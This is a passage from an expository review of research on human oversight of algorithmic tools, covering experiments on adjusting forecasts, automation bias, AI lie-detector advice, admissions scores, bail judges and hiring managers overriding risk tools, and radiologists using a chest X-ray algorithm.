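Participants who could adjust the model made more accurate forecasts overall than those who could not, because more of them used it, not because their adjustments were good. Dietvorst and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which people's adjustments often made algorithmic forecasts worse. In their third study, people who could modify the model were more satisfied with the process, thought better of the model and were more likely to choose an algorithm again.

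One group in the first of these studies saw the model's forecasts and could use them however they liked. Their forecasts were 8.2 percentiles from the model's on average, while those of people who didn't see the model's forecasts were 18.7 percentiles away. If the two groups would otherwise have made similar forecasts, this amounts to a weight on advice of about 0.56, much higher than most of the choices in the 2015 studies would suggest. But the participants saw the advice before forming their own view, which may be why they stayed close to it.

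These results suggest an argument for human review that doesn't require reviewers to be accurate. If a doctor or judge is free to ignore a tool, letting them adjust its output slightly may get them to use it, and the gain from using it could exceed the harm from their adjustments. The argument is much weaker for an agency that doesn't need anyone's consent to apply the tool. The law also requires far more human control than it takes to persuade people to use a tool. A reviewer who could move a score by only two points would not have the authority that meaningful human involvement requires.

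Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova, describes an experiment that tested whether people like having control and how control affects results. In the autumn of 2021, 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, used short personal profiles to predict how other people had done in a mathematics test. They could get a recommendation from either a statistical model or other people who had done the task. Sele and Chugunova had picked human estimates that closely matched the model's, so both sources gave almost identical recommendations for each profile. The students did not know this, but they knew that both sources were equally accurate, missing by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

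When the Zurich students had to accept the recommendation unchanged, they chose the algorithm over equally accurate humans 66 per cent of the time. The share rose by 7 percentage points when they could adjust it. They showed algorithm appreciation even though they knew the algorithm was imperfect. The difference from the 32 per cent in the American study probably has much to do with the fact that the Americans could rely on their own judgment, whereas the Zurich students were choosing between two outside sources.

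Being able to adjust the recommendations also made students more confident in their predictions, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. For recommendations from the algorithm alone, the loss of accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance. More worryingly, with both sources, students were less likely to adjust a recommendation with a large error than one with a small error, and when they did adjust it, they tended to change it by less.

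This is close to the opposite of what lawmakers want, since human review is supposed to be most useful when the algorithm is badly wrong. A likely reason is that the profile contained no sign of the error. If a pupil with poor grades and no interest in mathematics did brilliantly in the test, the algorithm would predict a low score, and a student who read the same facts would find that prediction sensible. The algorithm's largest errors will often come from cases in which the recorded facts are misleading, and a reviewer who has only those facts is likely to be misled as well.

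### Accepting bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. It can lead to errors of omission, as when a pilot overlooks a falling fuel gauge because no alarm has sounded, and errors of commission, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a fire alarm, even though every other instrument reads normal. The Detroit arrest that followed a clearly wrong facial recognition match was an error of commission, since the officers could have compared the photographs themselves.

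Automation bias differs from reasonable trust because its definition requires that other evidence be available. The Zurich students who left the worst recommendations unchanged may have had no sign that anything was wrong. Another result from the experiment looks more like a bias. The students were less likely to adjust a recommendation from the algorithm than a nearly identical one from other people, even though they knew that the two sources were equally accurate.

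Green and Chen cite research in which people relied on algorithms that were described to them as having low accuracy. In other research, people trusted algorithms that the experimenters had described as accurate but that produced random information.

Green and Chen also tested whether their own participants could tell good advice from bad. They compared the weight people gave to each of the tool's predictions with how accurate that prediction turned out to be, for five ways of presenting the advice in each of two tasks. People relied more on the tool when its predictions were better in only one of the ten comparisons. They relied on it less in three, and there was no clear relationship in the other six. Participants' confidence in their decisions didn't reliably indicate their accuracy either, and in two of the conditions about borrowers the more confident people did worse.

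The comparison is a little harsh on the participants. A tool may reasonably estimate a defendant's risk of missing court at 20 per cent, and if the defendant does miss court, the prediction scores poorly even though nobody could have foreseen the outcome. Even a perfect reviewer would therefore show only a modest relationship between reliance and the quality of the predictions. But chance does not explain why reliance sometimes fell as the predictions improved.

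### Rejecting good advice

People can also make very accurate advice worse, even when they know how accurate it is. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people read ten written accounts of operations, car accidents and missed deadlines at work, half of which were lies. They rated each account from definitely deceptive to definitely truthful after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI lie detector. The researchers had constructed these ratings themselves, which let them set the detector's accuracy at 89 per cent for one group and 54 per cent for the other.

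Loconte and colleagues measured performance as the chance that a randomly chosen true account was rated more truthful than a randomly chosen lie. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1.

| Detector | Detector alone | People who saw its ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Weak | 0.54 | 0.57 |

The people with the accurate detector did far better than those with the weak one, so they must have given it considerable weight, but they lost much of its advantage. Those with the weak detector scored only slightly better than the detector itself, and the difference could be due to chance. Loconte and colleagues cite an earlier study with a similar result, in which an algorithm alone told lies from truths with 69 per cent accuracy, but accuracy fell to about the level of guessing when people could adjust or overrule it.

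Participants were more reluctant to accept ratings of deception than ratings of truthfulness. They moved the accurate detector's rating towards truthful by an average of 17 points out of 100 when it rated an account as deceptive, but towards deceptive by only about 3 points when it rated an account as truthful. They also made larger changes to more confident ratings of deception. A confident rating leaves more room for a large change, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because changes did not grow in the same way for more confident ratings of truthfulness.

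Even if it is worse to accuse an honest person than to believe a liar, caution about accusations would not by itself have lowered the score from 0.90 to 0.76. Loconte and colleagues suggest that the social consequences of an accusation, along with a general habit of assuming honesty, help to explain the results. But the score depends only on the order in which people rank the accounts, and that order would have stayed the same if everybody had shifted their ratings towards honesty by the same rule. The drop means that participants reordered the accounts, ranking some lies above true stories that the detector had placed correctly.

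Overconfidence probably contributed. After the task, participants compared themselves with the detector on a scale from 1 (the algorithm was better) to 10 (they were better). The group with the accurate detector averaged just under 6, slightly in their own favour. According to research reviewed by Loconte and colleagues, lay people detect lies no better than chance, and police officers are not significantly better. Participants who rated themselves above the detector also tended to depart further from its judgments.

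The detector's errors in this study were random and unrelated to the wording of the accounts, so any real ability to spot a lie in the text would have been useful. The participants either lacked that ability or could not combine it with the ratings. This weakens the argument that reviewers cannot add anything when they have the same evidence as the algorithm.

### Equal reliance with unequal results

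Some of these experiments seem to show that people trust algorithms too little, and others that they trust them too much. The same people can do both in a single task, by rejecting some good advice and accepting some bad advice. Their average reliance does not show which advice they accepted and which they rejected.

A hypothetical tool advises on 100 yes-or-no decisions and is right on 80. Three reviewers each follow its advice 80 times and overrule it 20 times.

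| Reviewer | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrules only wrong advice | 80 | 0 | 100 |
| Overrules at random | 64 | 16 | 68 |
| Overrules only right advice | 60 | 20 | 60 |

The tool alone would make 80 correct decisions. One reviewer gets every decision right and the other two do worse than the tool alone, although all three rely on it equally often. An employer who counted their overrides could not tell the reviewers apart, and neither could a court that asked only how strongly each one draws on the tool, which is roughly the European test in the SCHUFA case.

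The example also shows why general advice to trust algorithms more, or less, is unreliable. If all three reviewers followed the tool every time, they would each get 80 decisions right. The two poor reviewers would do better, but the good one would get 20 fewer right. An institution therefore needs to know how its reviewers' overrides turned out before it tells them to trust the tool more or less.

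The Zurich students somewhat resembled the reviewer in the last row, since they were more inclined to leave large errors alone than small ones. Green and Chen's participants were mostly closer to the reviewer who overrules at random. On average, they gave too little weight to the predictions of such an accurate tool. Giving every prediction more weight would have meant accepting more of the bad ones, but it would still have improved the results overall, because the tool did better alone than with them.

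The same difficulty arises with numerical estimates, since the best weight to give advice depends on what the person knows about each case. Comparing an average weight with the best one can show whether people generally rely on advice too little or too much, but not whether they rely on it in the right cases.

### Admissions officers

Professionals with years of experience might respond to advice differently from students and online workers. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a large experiment that varied algorithmic advice in real admissions decisions at a highly selective American university during the 2022 season.

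Lee and colleagues ran an experiment at a university that had made standardised test scores optional and had seen applications rise. The university showed its admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant to help them decide where to spend their time. The score predicted the applicant's chance of admission from the university's past decisions. Lee and colleagues built two models that were about equally accurate and differed only in the years of past data they used, but the models gave different scores to 73 per cent of the 19,545 applicants. Officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random, and did not know which model it came from.

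If officers relied heavily on the score, applicants who happened to have the higher of their two scores shown should have been admitted more often. Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, the admission rate was 0.42 percentage points higher when officers saw the higher score. A difference at least this large would appear by chance about one time in five even if the score had no effect. The difference also did not grow steadily as the gap between the two scores widened.

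Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions were largely unaffected by arbitrary differences between the models, such as which years of data a programmer had used. But the experiment does not rule out an effect large enough to matter to applicants. The margin of error runs from a drop of about 0.2 percentage points in the admission rate to a rise of about 1.1 points. About 4 per cent of the applicants in this group got in when officers saw the lower score, so a rise of 1.1 points would increase their chances by more than a quarter.

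The experiment was also not designed to show whether the officers gave the score the right weight. Admissions decisions have no correct answer to compare them with, since a university tries to assemble a class, not just pick the applicants with the best prospects. The average effect could be small because officers paid little attention to the score, or because some followed it while others reacted against it.

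The officers may well have been right to give the score little weight. The models used information from the application form, which the officers could also read, and the officers had recommendation letters that the models lacked. A score that only summarises what an expert has already read carefully should get little extra weight, because giving it more would count the same facts twice. But an officer who skimmed the form could have learned more from the score. The admission rates cannot show whether officers ignored the score because they had read the file closely or because they disliked the idea of a computer judging students.

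## Overrides by judges and hiring managers

Bail and routine hiring decisions come closer to having a correct answer than university admissions do, because court records show whether a released defendant returned to court and personnel records show how long a new employee stayed. Economists have used these records to find out whether judges and managers improve on an algorithm when they overrule it.

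### Outcomes nobody sees

The records don't show whether a jailed defendant would have missed a court date or whether a rejected applicant would have quit. If a tool recommends releasing someone and the judge jails him, nobody finds out whether she was right. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call this the selective label problem in *Man and Machine*, their review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts.

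A researcher who assumes that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score may understate the risk they posed. A judge may have jailed a defendant because she noticed something alarming that the score leaves out, and the assumption could then make her sound decision look needlessly harsh.

Many courts offer a way around the problem because they assign cases more or less by chance, for example according to who is on duty, and some judges release far more people than others. Suppose two judges each receive 100 defendants with low risk scores. The lenient judge releases 98, and 14 of them miss court or face a new arrest. If she had released the other two as well, the total would have been between 14 and 16. Since chance decided which judge each defendant got, the total should be about the same for the strict judge if he released all of his. He releases 80,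 of whom 12 miss court or face a new arrest, so the 20 he jailed would have added only about two to four more. That is a rate of 10 to 20 per cent among the people he jailed, compared with 15 per cent among those he released, so he may have done no better than if he had chosen whom to jail at random.

With 100 cases each, chance could easily produce this result, so real studies need thousands. They also need a judge who releases nearly everyone. Without one, researchers can plot each judge's release rate against the rate of trouble among those the judge released, and extend the trend to a release rate of 100 per cent. The further they extend it, the more the answer depends on which line they choose.

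Random assignment does not show whether a judge who released a high-risk defendant misjudged the risk or thought it worth taking. Much of the research therefore concerns bail, where the law often gives judges a narrow task. In New York City, for instance, judges decide based on whether a defendant would fail to appear in court, according to *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024).

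### New York judges and a simulated rival

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a machine-learning model on New York bail cases from 2008 to 2013, using only information that judges had at the hearing. The judges never saw its predictions, so they had nothing to override. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated what would have happened if the model had chosen whom to jail. They used differences in leniency between judges to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, and tried a range of assumptions about the defendants whom even the most lenient judges had jailed.

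In the simulations, the model could reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without increasing crime. Crime here meant mainly failure to appear. In either case, the model could also reduce racial disparities.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the judges were most likely to release high-risk defendants if the current charge was minor, and treated low-risk defendants as dangerous if the charge was serious. The additional defendants jailed by stricter judges came from across the whole range of predicted risk, rather than mainly from the riskiest.

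A second model, trained to imitate the judges' decisions, also did better than the judges. The model kept the judges' regular habits, including too much attention to the charge. It left out whatever varied between cases that looked the same on paper, including the judge's mood, the defendant's manner and any real knowledge the judge had that wasn't in the file. Leaving all of these out improved the results, so the judges' extra knowledge must have improved decisions less than the other variation harmed them.

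These gains may be overstated if judges had aims that the model ignored. A judge who worries that a man will lose his job may release him when she would jail someone else who posed the same risk, and the simulation would count that as an error. The gains remained when Kleinberg and colleagues allowed for concern about employment and marital status, but no study can test every aim. Ashesh Rambachan later analysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want. He estimated that at least 20 per cent of the judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. That figure is a minimum, so it does not show that the other 80 per cent predict well. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, he found that an algorithm could improve on the judges where they made these mistakes, but that whether it should replace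 all their decisions depended on what the policy-maker valued.

### Overruling a risk tool

Many courts now show judges a risk score and let them depart from it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large, unnamed mid-Atlantic city. A tool that the city had developed and updated several times rated each defendant from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and, separately, for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone with a 6 for new arrests, which was about 16 per cent of cases. The judges overrode 54 per cent of the recommendations to detain and 12 per cent of those to release, or 18 per cent overall.

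Angelova and colleagues counted either a missed court date or a new arrest before trial as misconduct. They compared each judge's misconduct rate with the tool's at that judge's own release rate, which separates leniency from bad forecasting. A judge who only wants to release more people than the tool advises can go further down its ranking from safest to riskiest. She will override it often, but her misconduct rate will equal the tool's at the same release rate. The two rates differ only if she ranks defendants differently. Checking whether more than half of a reviewer's overrides are right would be simpler, but it would not work here because most defendants commit no misconduct even when their scores are high.

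On average, the judges' departures from the ranking raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. An estimated 90 per cent of judges did worse than the tool, and 69 per cent did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random. The second estimate is much less certain, with an uncertainty range of about 41 to 97 per cent.

| Group | Misconduct rate if released |
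|---|---|
| Defendants the judges released | 15.9% |
| All defendants (estimated) | 14.7% |
| Defendants the tool would release (estimated) | 13.8% |

The tool was not very powerful, since following it would have lowered the misconduct rate by only about one point compared with releasing everybody. The judges did badly mainly because the people they released were, if anything, riskier than the average defendant. They released 83 per cent of defendants, so the figures imply that only about 9 per cent of those who stayed in jail would have missed court or faced a new arrest. That number is rough, because a one-point error in the 14.7 per cent figure would change it by about six points.

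Angelova and colleagues note that releasing everyone would therefore give a lower misconduct rate among released defendants than the judges achieved. With more people free, however, the number who got into trouble would rise from about 13 to about 15 in every 100 of all defendants, but about 1,950 more people a year would stay out of jail.

The judges might have been pursuing other aims, even though the law in this city requires them to consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 per cent of judges did worse than the tool. Within every group they defined by race, age, education or the seriousness of the charge, at least 74 per cent of judges did worse, which a general wish to spare the young, for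 example, cannot explain. These checks would not detect a preference based on something missing from the data, such as a sick child at home. But mercy of that kind explains releases better than it explains jailing so many people who would have caused no trouble.

Bail is a more serious complication, because judges in this city often set an amount, and defendants who could not pay it stayed in jail and counted as detained. A judge who sets an amount she expects the defendant to pay has not decided to jail him. Some of the apparent overrides may therefore reflect wrong guesses about defendants' finances, which the file did not cover. Angelova and colleagues treat a high bail as a decision to detain, which is often realistic. The results are still evidence against the way this court used its discretion, but they are weaker evidence about how well judges predict behaviour.

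The judges also had little chance to learn anything that the tool had not already taken into account. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which took less than five minutes by video, and they rarely asked the defendant a question. Half an hour with each defendant might make their overrides more useful, or might just give them more irrelevant details to react to.

### The judges who beat the tool

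The remaining 10 per cent of judges, about six of the 62, did better than the tool, and luck does not seem to be the main reason. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and found a correlation of 0.64 between performance in the two halves, after allowing for statistical noise. The estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to rank them, so the researchers divided the judges into those who had very probably done worse than the tool and everybody else.

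The stronger group overrode the tool as often as the weaker one, and both groups did so for defendants with similar scores and records. Years of experience, a law degree and political party made no detectable difference. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group, though the margin of error is almost as large as the estimate.

The weaker and stronger judges used private information differently. Some of this information, such as a defendant's address and a pretrial officer's warnings, was in the report to the judge. The weaker judges were more likely to jail someone who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were also more likely to release people whom the officer had flagged as a threat or who faced a charge of violence against an adult, although both facts did predict misconduct.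 In a survey, the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race when setting bail, while the stronger judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford.

Poor habits like these account for only part of the harm. The weaker judges raised misconduct by 3.5 points compared with the tool. Angelova and colleagues built a model that copied the consistent patterns in these judges' decisions, including how they used the extra facts in the report, and it raised misconduct by only 1.0 point. The remaining 2.5 points came from variation that nobody could predict from the file. Some of that variation may come from judges misreading things they knew, but much of it looks like noise.

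One test measured noise in judges' decisions directly. Occasionally a judge heard the case of a defendant who had been arrested for a homicide, rape or similar crime while on pretrial release, usually after a different judge had released him. A judge can learn almost nothing about the next defendant from such a case, yet release rates fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points over the judge's next four shifts, returning to normal by the last. The drop came almost entirely from the weaker judges.

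A judge is giving her own impressions too much weight if her overrides of the tool do no better than chance, so this finding is good evidence of over-weighting in one court. It is weaker evidence that the judges were overconfident, because noise could produce the same results.

The stronger judges' success has another possible explanation. They were 12.8 percentage points more likely to order supervision before trial, 9.3 points more likely to impose drug and alcohol conditions, and 7.2 points more likely to forbid contact with particular people. The analysis assumes that a defendant's risk of misconduct is the same whoever hears the case. If treatment and supervision reduce that risk, these judges may be better at preventing misconduct than at predicting it. They would still be adding something the tool cannot, but other judges could copy the conditions without any special insight into defendants.

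A uniform rule works badly for such a mixed group. If every judge had to follow the tool's ranking, misconduct in this city would probably fall, but the court would lose the improvements that some judges make on the ranking. Letting every judge override the tool keeps those improvements, but the other judges' overrides do more harm than the improvements do good. The court could not learn which judges to trust from the number of overrides each one makes.

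### Leniency, blame and race

Sentencing judges may legitimately consider much more than risk. According to *Judging Risk*, an article in the *California Law Review*, Virginia was the first state to put risk assessment into its sentencing guidelines, so that judges could give alternative sentences to the lowest-risk drug and property offenders. Judges were free to ignore the scores. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) evaluated the results in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*.

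The scores influenced judges, who gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores. But Stevenson and Doleac found no detectable improvement in public safety and no fall in incarceration. An abstract for Stevenson's talk on the study, Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021), says judges were explicitly told that the tool was supposed to lower the prison population. The 2019 version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* reports that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

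Judges' leniency toward young defendants is part of the explanation. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, but Virginia's judges systematically gave young people lighter sentences than their scores suggested. The Washington Informer, a newspaper, reports that Stevenson and Doleac attribute this to the long-standing practice of treating youth as a mitigating factor rather than to an error in prediction. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a short sentence may agree with the forecast but think it should not decide the case. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that judges overrate their own predictions.

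The two economists also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool's recommendations to divert people from prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise the result as shorter sentences and less incarceration, but slightly more reoffending. The legislature had wanted roughly that trade-off, so the judges' discretion frustrated its policy without clearly making the public less safe. One weakness of the simulation is that it assumes people who went to prison would otherwise have reoffended at the same rate as people with the same score who were not imprisoned, an assumption that studies of random assignment try to avoid.

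Judges' departures from the Virginia tool also varied with race. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that being married or employed was associated with more lenient sentences than the tool advised, and being black with longer ones. They suggest bias may be the cause. Race could be correlated with an unrecorded factor that judges may properly consider, but no lawful aim requires longer sentences for defendants because they are black. The overrides therefore include both leniency that many people would defend and a racial disparity that few would.

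A score can also affect groups differently because judges interpret it differently. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an experiment in which judges read about a defendant's offence, criminal record and social background. Some also received an estimate of how likely he was to reoffend.

| Defendant | Chance of incarceration without a risk estimate | With a risk estimate |
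|---|---|---|
| Affluent | 59.5% | 44.4% |
| Relatively poor | 45.8% | 61.2% |

Judges were harsher towards the affluent defendant without the risk estimate and harsher towards the poor one with it. They may have treated poverty as an excuse when thinking about blame, but as a sign of danger once the estimate drew their attention to risk. The cases were hypothetical. But if judges react this way in court, the estimate changes what they care about as well as what they expect, so a single weight can't describe its effect.

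Judges also have to think about their own reputations. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in Kentucky, where bail judges received an explicit recommendation in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 40 per cent. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduces the blame a judge would face if a released defendant committed a violent crime, because the judge could point out that the tool advised release. Judges could also be treating the recommendation as expert advice about where to set the threshold for leniency, and the size of the effect alone cannot rule that out.

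Judges' behaviour around elections gives some support to the idea that fear of blame affects overrides. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a competitive election, bail judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. The defendants' risk probably did not change with the electoral calendar. The judges had apparently been overriding the tool in cases where they were willing to take a risk, and stopped when they could lose their jobs over a visible mistake.

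A risk score doesn't account for a judge's wish to show mercy to young defendants or her fear of bad publicity. A legislature may want judges to keep showing mercy, but it has no reason to protect a judge's freedom to jail someone for the sake of her career.

### A randomised trial

These studies rely on comparisons that the courts happened to make possible. Imai, Ben-Michael and colleagues instead ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, the tool that New Jersey also uses, and reported it in papers published in 2023 and 2025. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe it as the first field trial of its kind. It covered 1,891 cases in a court where judges chose between release on a signature, a small cash bail and a large one. The judge saw the assessment in a randomly selected set of cases and decided the rest without it.

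Judges who saw the assessment followed its recommendation about 70 per cent of the time, but their decisions were neither more nor less accurate than those of judges who did not see it. Seeing the assessment did not significantly change how often judges were too harsh on people who would have stayed out of trouble or too lenient with people who would not. The result was the same for men and women and for different racial groups.

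The trial could easily have missed an effect as large as the 2.4 percentage points by which judges fell short in the mid-Atlantic city. The main outcomes occurred in about 30 per cent of cases. If the two groups were equal in size, the margin of error on a difference between them would be about 4 points in either direction.

Randomising the advice shows what happens when a court gives judges a tool, but not directly what would happen if they could no longer override it. To address that, Ben-Michael and colleagues also compared the judges' unaided decisions with the tool's own recommendations. The tool misclassified more people and more often recommended cash bail for defendants who would not have reoffended. The judges' overrides may have prevented the tool from doing harm in this court.

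This is compatible with the finding that 90 per cent of judges elsewhere did worse than a tool, because the tools and the decisions differed. The mid-Atlantic city built its tool from data on its own defendants and kept it up to date, whereas the Public Safety Assessment is a general formula with nine factors. The trial also concerned cash bail, and a recommendation can be too harsh about cash even if the tool ranks defendants sensibly. Neither result is enough to tell whether judges in a third city give their own judgment too much weight.

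Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the research as a whole that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges do not appear to rely on them too much. The evidence supports the first conclusion better than the second, because the trial's judges departed from the tool in three in ten cases but may have accepted poor advice in some of the rest.

### Managers who overruled a hiring test

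Recruiters have less claim than judges to decide on moral grounds, and employers can say fairly clearly what they want. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that employed people in the same kind of low-skilled service job, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. Turnover was a constant problem. The median employee left after 99 days, the first several weeks of which were paid training.

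The firms introduced an online test of skills, personality and suitability for the job, which rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers received the ratings and could hire whomever they preferred. The firms adopted the test at different times in different places, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare employees hired with it and without it. Workers hired after its introduction stayed about 25 per cent longer. Managers therefore did better with the test than without it, but this comparison did not show whether they should have overruled it as often as they did.

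The study measured this with an exception rate. Each hired yellow applicant adds one exception for every unhired green applicant, and each hired red adds one for every unhired yellow or green. The rate is the total number of exceptions divided by the largest number possible. Suppose ten greens and ten yellows apply, and a manager hires four greens and one yellow. Six greens go unhired, so there are 6 exceptions. Hiring five yellows instead would have produced 50, so the rate is 12 per cent. The average across almost 3,700 groups of applicants was 22 per cent.

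Hoffman and colleagues studied 445 managers and about 91,000 people hired after testing began, comparing managers at the same location who faced similar applicants. A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average, or about 10 percentage points, hired people who stayed roughly 6 per cent less time. Locations where managers made more exceptions also gained much less from introducing the test. If managers had mostly overruled the test because they knew something useful, those who made more exceptions should have made better hires.

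This evidence is weaker than random assignment of cases would provide. The data show who was hired but not who received an offer. A manager who offered the job to every green applicant, and hired a yellow only after the greens declined, would appear in the data to have overruled the test. That manager's workplace might also be unattractive, so that employees leave quickly whatever their rating. Hoffman and colleagues adjusted for location, the local labour market and the mix of applicants. The result also held when they included only cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where managers were less likely to have run out of greens.

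Comparing managers cannot show that the ideal number of exceptions is zero, because everyone's first few exceptions may be sound, with some managers going on to make bad ones. To test individual exceptions, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over one month but who started work in a later month. This partly solves the problem of missing outcomes for rejected candidates. Greens passed over for a red stayed about 14 per cent longer than the red, and yellows passed over for a red stayed about 12 per cent longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4 per cent longer than the yellow, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

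So the case against hiring applicants rated red is fairly strong, while hiring one rated yellow ahead of one rated green may have done little harm. One doubt is that applicants who were still available a month or more later may have had few other offers, and such people tend to stay in a job. Hoffman and colleagues found no link between these delays and worker quality, which makes this explanation less likely.

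Managers might also have made exceptions for applicants they expected to leave sooner but work better. Six of the firms supplied figures on output per hour for 62,427 workers. Exceptions had no clear relationship with output, and the estimates rule out all but a very small benefit, so good performers who leave early do not explain the result.

The study suggests that, from the employer's standpoint, these managers gave their own judgment too much weight, but it does not show why. Hoffman and colleagues model two kinds of manager in the same way. One trusts a misleading impression from an interview, and the other prefers applicants who share her interests even if they will not stay long. Only the first misjudges her own accuracy. Feedback on how past hires did might help her, while the second would need an incentive, such as pay that depends on how long recruits stay.

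The findings also come from jobs where people did simple work alone and were not supervised by the recruiters who hired them. Hoffman and colleagues expect private impressions to be more useful in skilled jobs with complex tasks, and they warn that limiting discretion could demoralise managers or silence those who have valuable information.

Among these recruiters, frequent overrides went with worse results, but the stronger and weaker bail judges overrode their tool equally often. This may be because an interview for a data-entry job reveals little that a long test has missed, so most overrides are errors. A bail report contains facts outside the score that do predict misconduct, so whether an override helps depends on whether the judge relies on those facts or on others, such as the defendant's lack of a telephone.

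## Doctors who share the algorithm's evidence

A radiologist who uses an image-reading algorithm relies mostly on the same image the algorithm analyzes, whereas a bail judge may know facts about a defendant that the risk tool lacks. The radiologist therefore has to work out how much of the algorithm's output is new information.

### An experiment with chest X-rays

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how well radiologists do this. They recruited 227 radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and gave them records from 324 past patients of Stanford University's healthcare system. The algorithm, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It uses only the image to estimate the probability of each of several conditions. The main analysis covers two broad ones, airspace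 opacity (a clouded area in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

The radiologists always saw the X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues varied whether they also saw the algorithm's probabilities and the clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results). For each condition, the radiologists gave a probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Some judged different patients under each of the four combinations of information. Others judged the same patients with and without the algorithm's probabilities. In one version of the experiment, they took a break of at least two weeks between the two judgments.

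Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so five experienced chest specialists at Mount Sinai assessed every case from the X-ray and the patient's history. Agarwal and colleagues counted a condition as present if the specialists' average estimate of its probability was above 50 per cent. Accuracy here means agreement with this panel, although other ways of setting the standard gave similar results. The algorithm did not see the history, which if anything puts it at a disadvantage.

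The algorithm scored 0.85, higher than 78 per cent of the radiologists, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking of cases scores 1. The best possible combination of its estimates with a radiologist's would have scored 0.88, so the radiologists' estimates contained useful information that the algorithm's lacked.

In practice, seeing the algorithm's probabilities did not bring the doctors' estimates any closer to the panel's verdicts on average. The doctors did not ignore the algorithm, since the gap between their estimates and the algorithm's shrank by 18 per cent. They also took 4 per cent longer when they saw its probabilities. Seeing the clinical history did bring their estimates closer to the panel's verdicts, by 4 per cent.

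The average combines gains and losses. Access to the algorithm's predictions improved accuracy when the algorithm was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the algorithm was uncertain. It helped radiologists who had been unsure, but harmed those who had been confident that the patient did not have the condition and were usually right. About 48 per cent of the radiologists did better with the algorithm.

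Distrust of the algorithm does not seem to explain the result. The radiologists studied the algorithm's record and 50 examples of its output before they started, and only 16 per cent said afterwards that it was inaccurate. Paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference. They were about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who had originally read the scans.

### Underuse and double counting

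To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much perfect reasoners would have revised their assessments in response to the algorithm. They trained a statistical model to predict the panel's verdict from the algorithm's probabilities and the radiologist's unaided ones. They then compared the model's predictions with 11,420 assessments that the same radiologists made of the same patients after seeing the algorithm's output.

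The comparison uses odds, the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the algorithm's evidence) + *d* × log(radiologist's own odds)

The strength of the algorithm's evidence is how many times more likely its output is if the patient has the condition than if not. A perfect reasoner has *b* and *d* both equal to 1 and calculates this strength given what she has already seen in the X-ray. If a doctor's *b* is smaller than her *d*, she underuses the algorithm relative to her own evidence. If she neglects the correlation between the algorithm's output and her own evidence, she calculates the strength as though she had not looked at the X-ray.

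The version of the model with correlation neglect fitted the radiologists' answers far better than the versions without it. In that version *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the algorithm's evidence less than a third of the weight they gave their own.

A hypothetical case shows how the two errors interact. Suppose 10 per cent of patients have a condition, and a radiologist puts one patient's chance of having it at 40 per cent, while the algorithm's estimate is 30 per cent. Taken alone, the algorithm's estimate is evidence for the condition, because it is three times the usual rate, and it multiplies the odds by almost four. A radiologist with the estimated weights would raise her own figure from 40 to about 50 per cent. But the algorithm's estimate is based on the same image and is lower than hers, so she should probably have lowered her figure.

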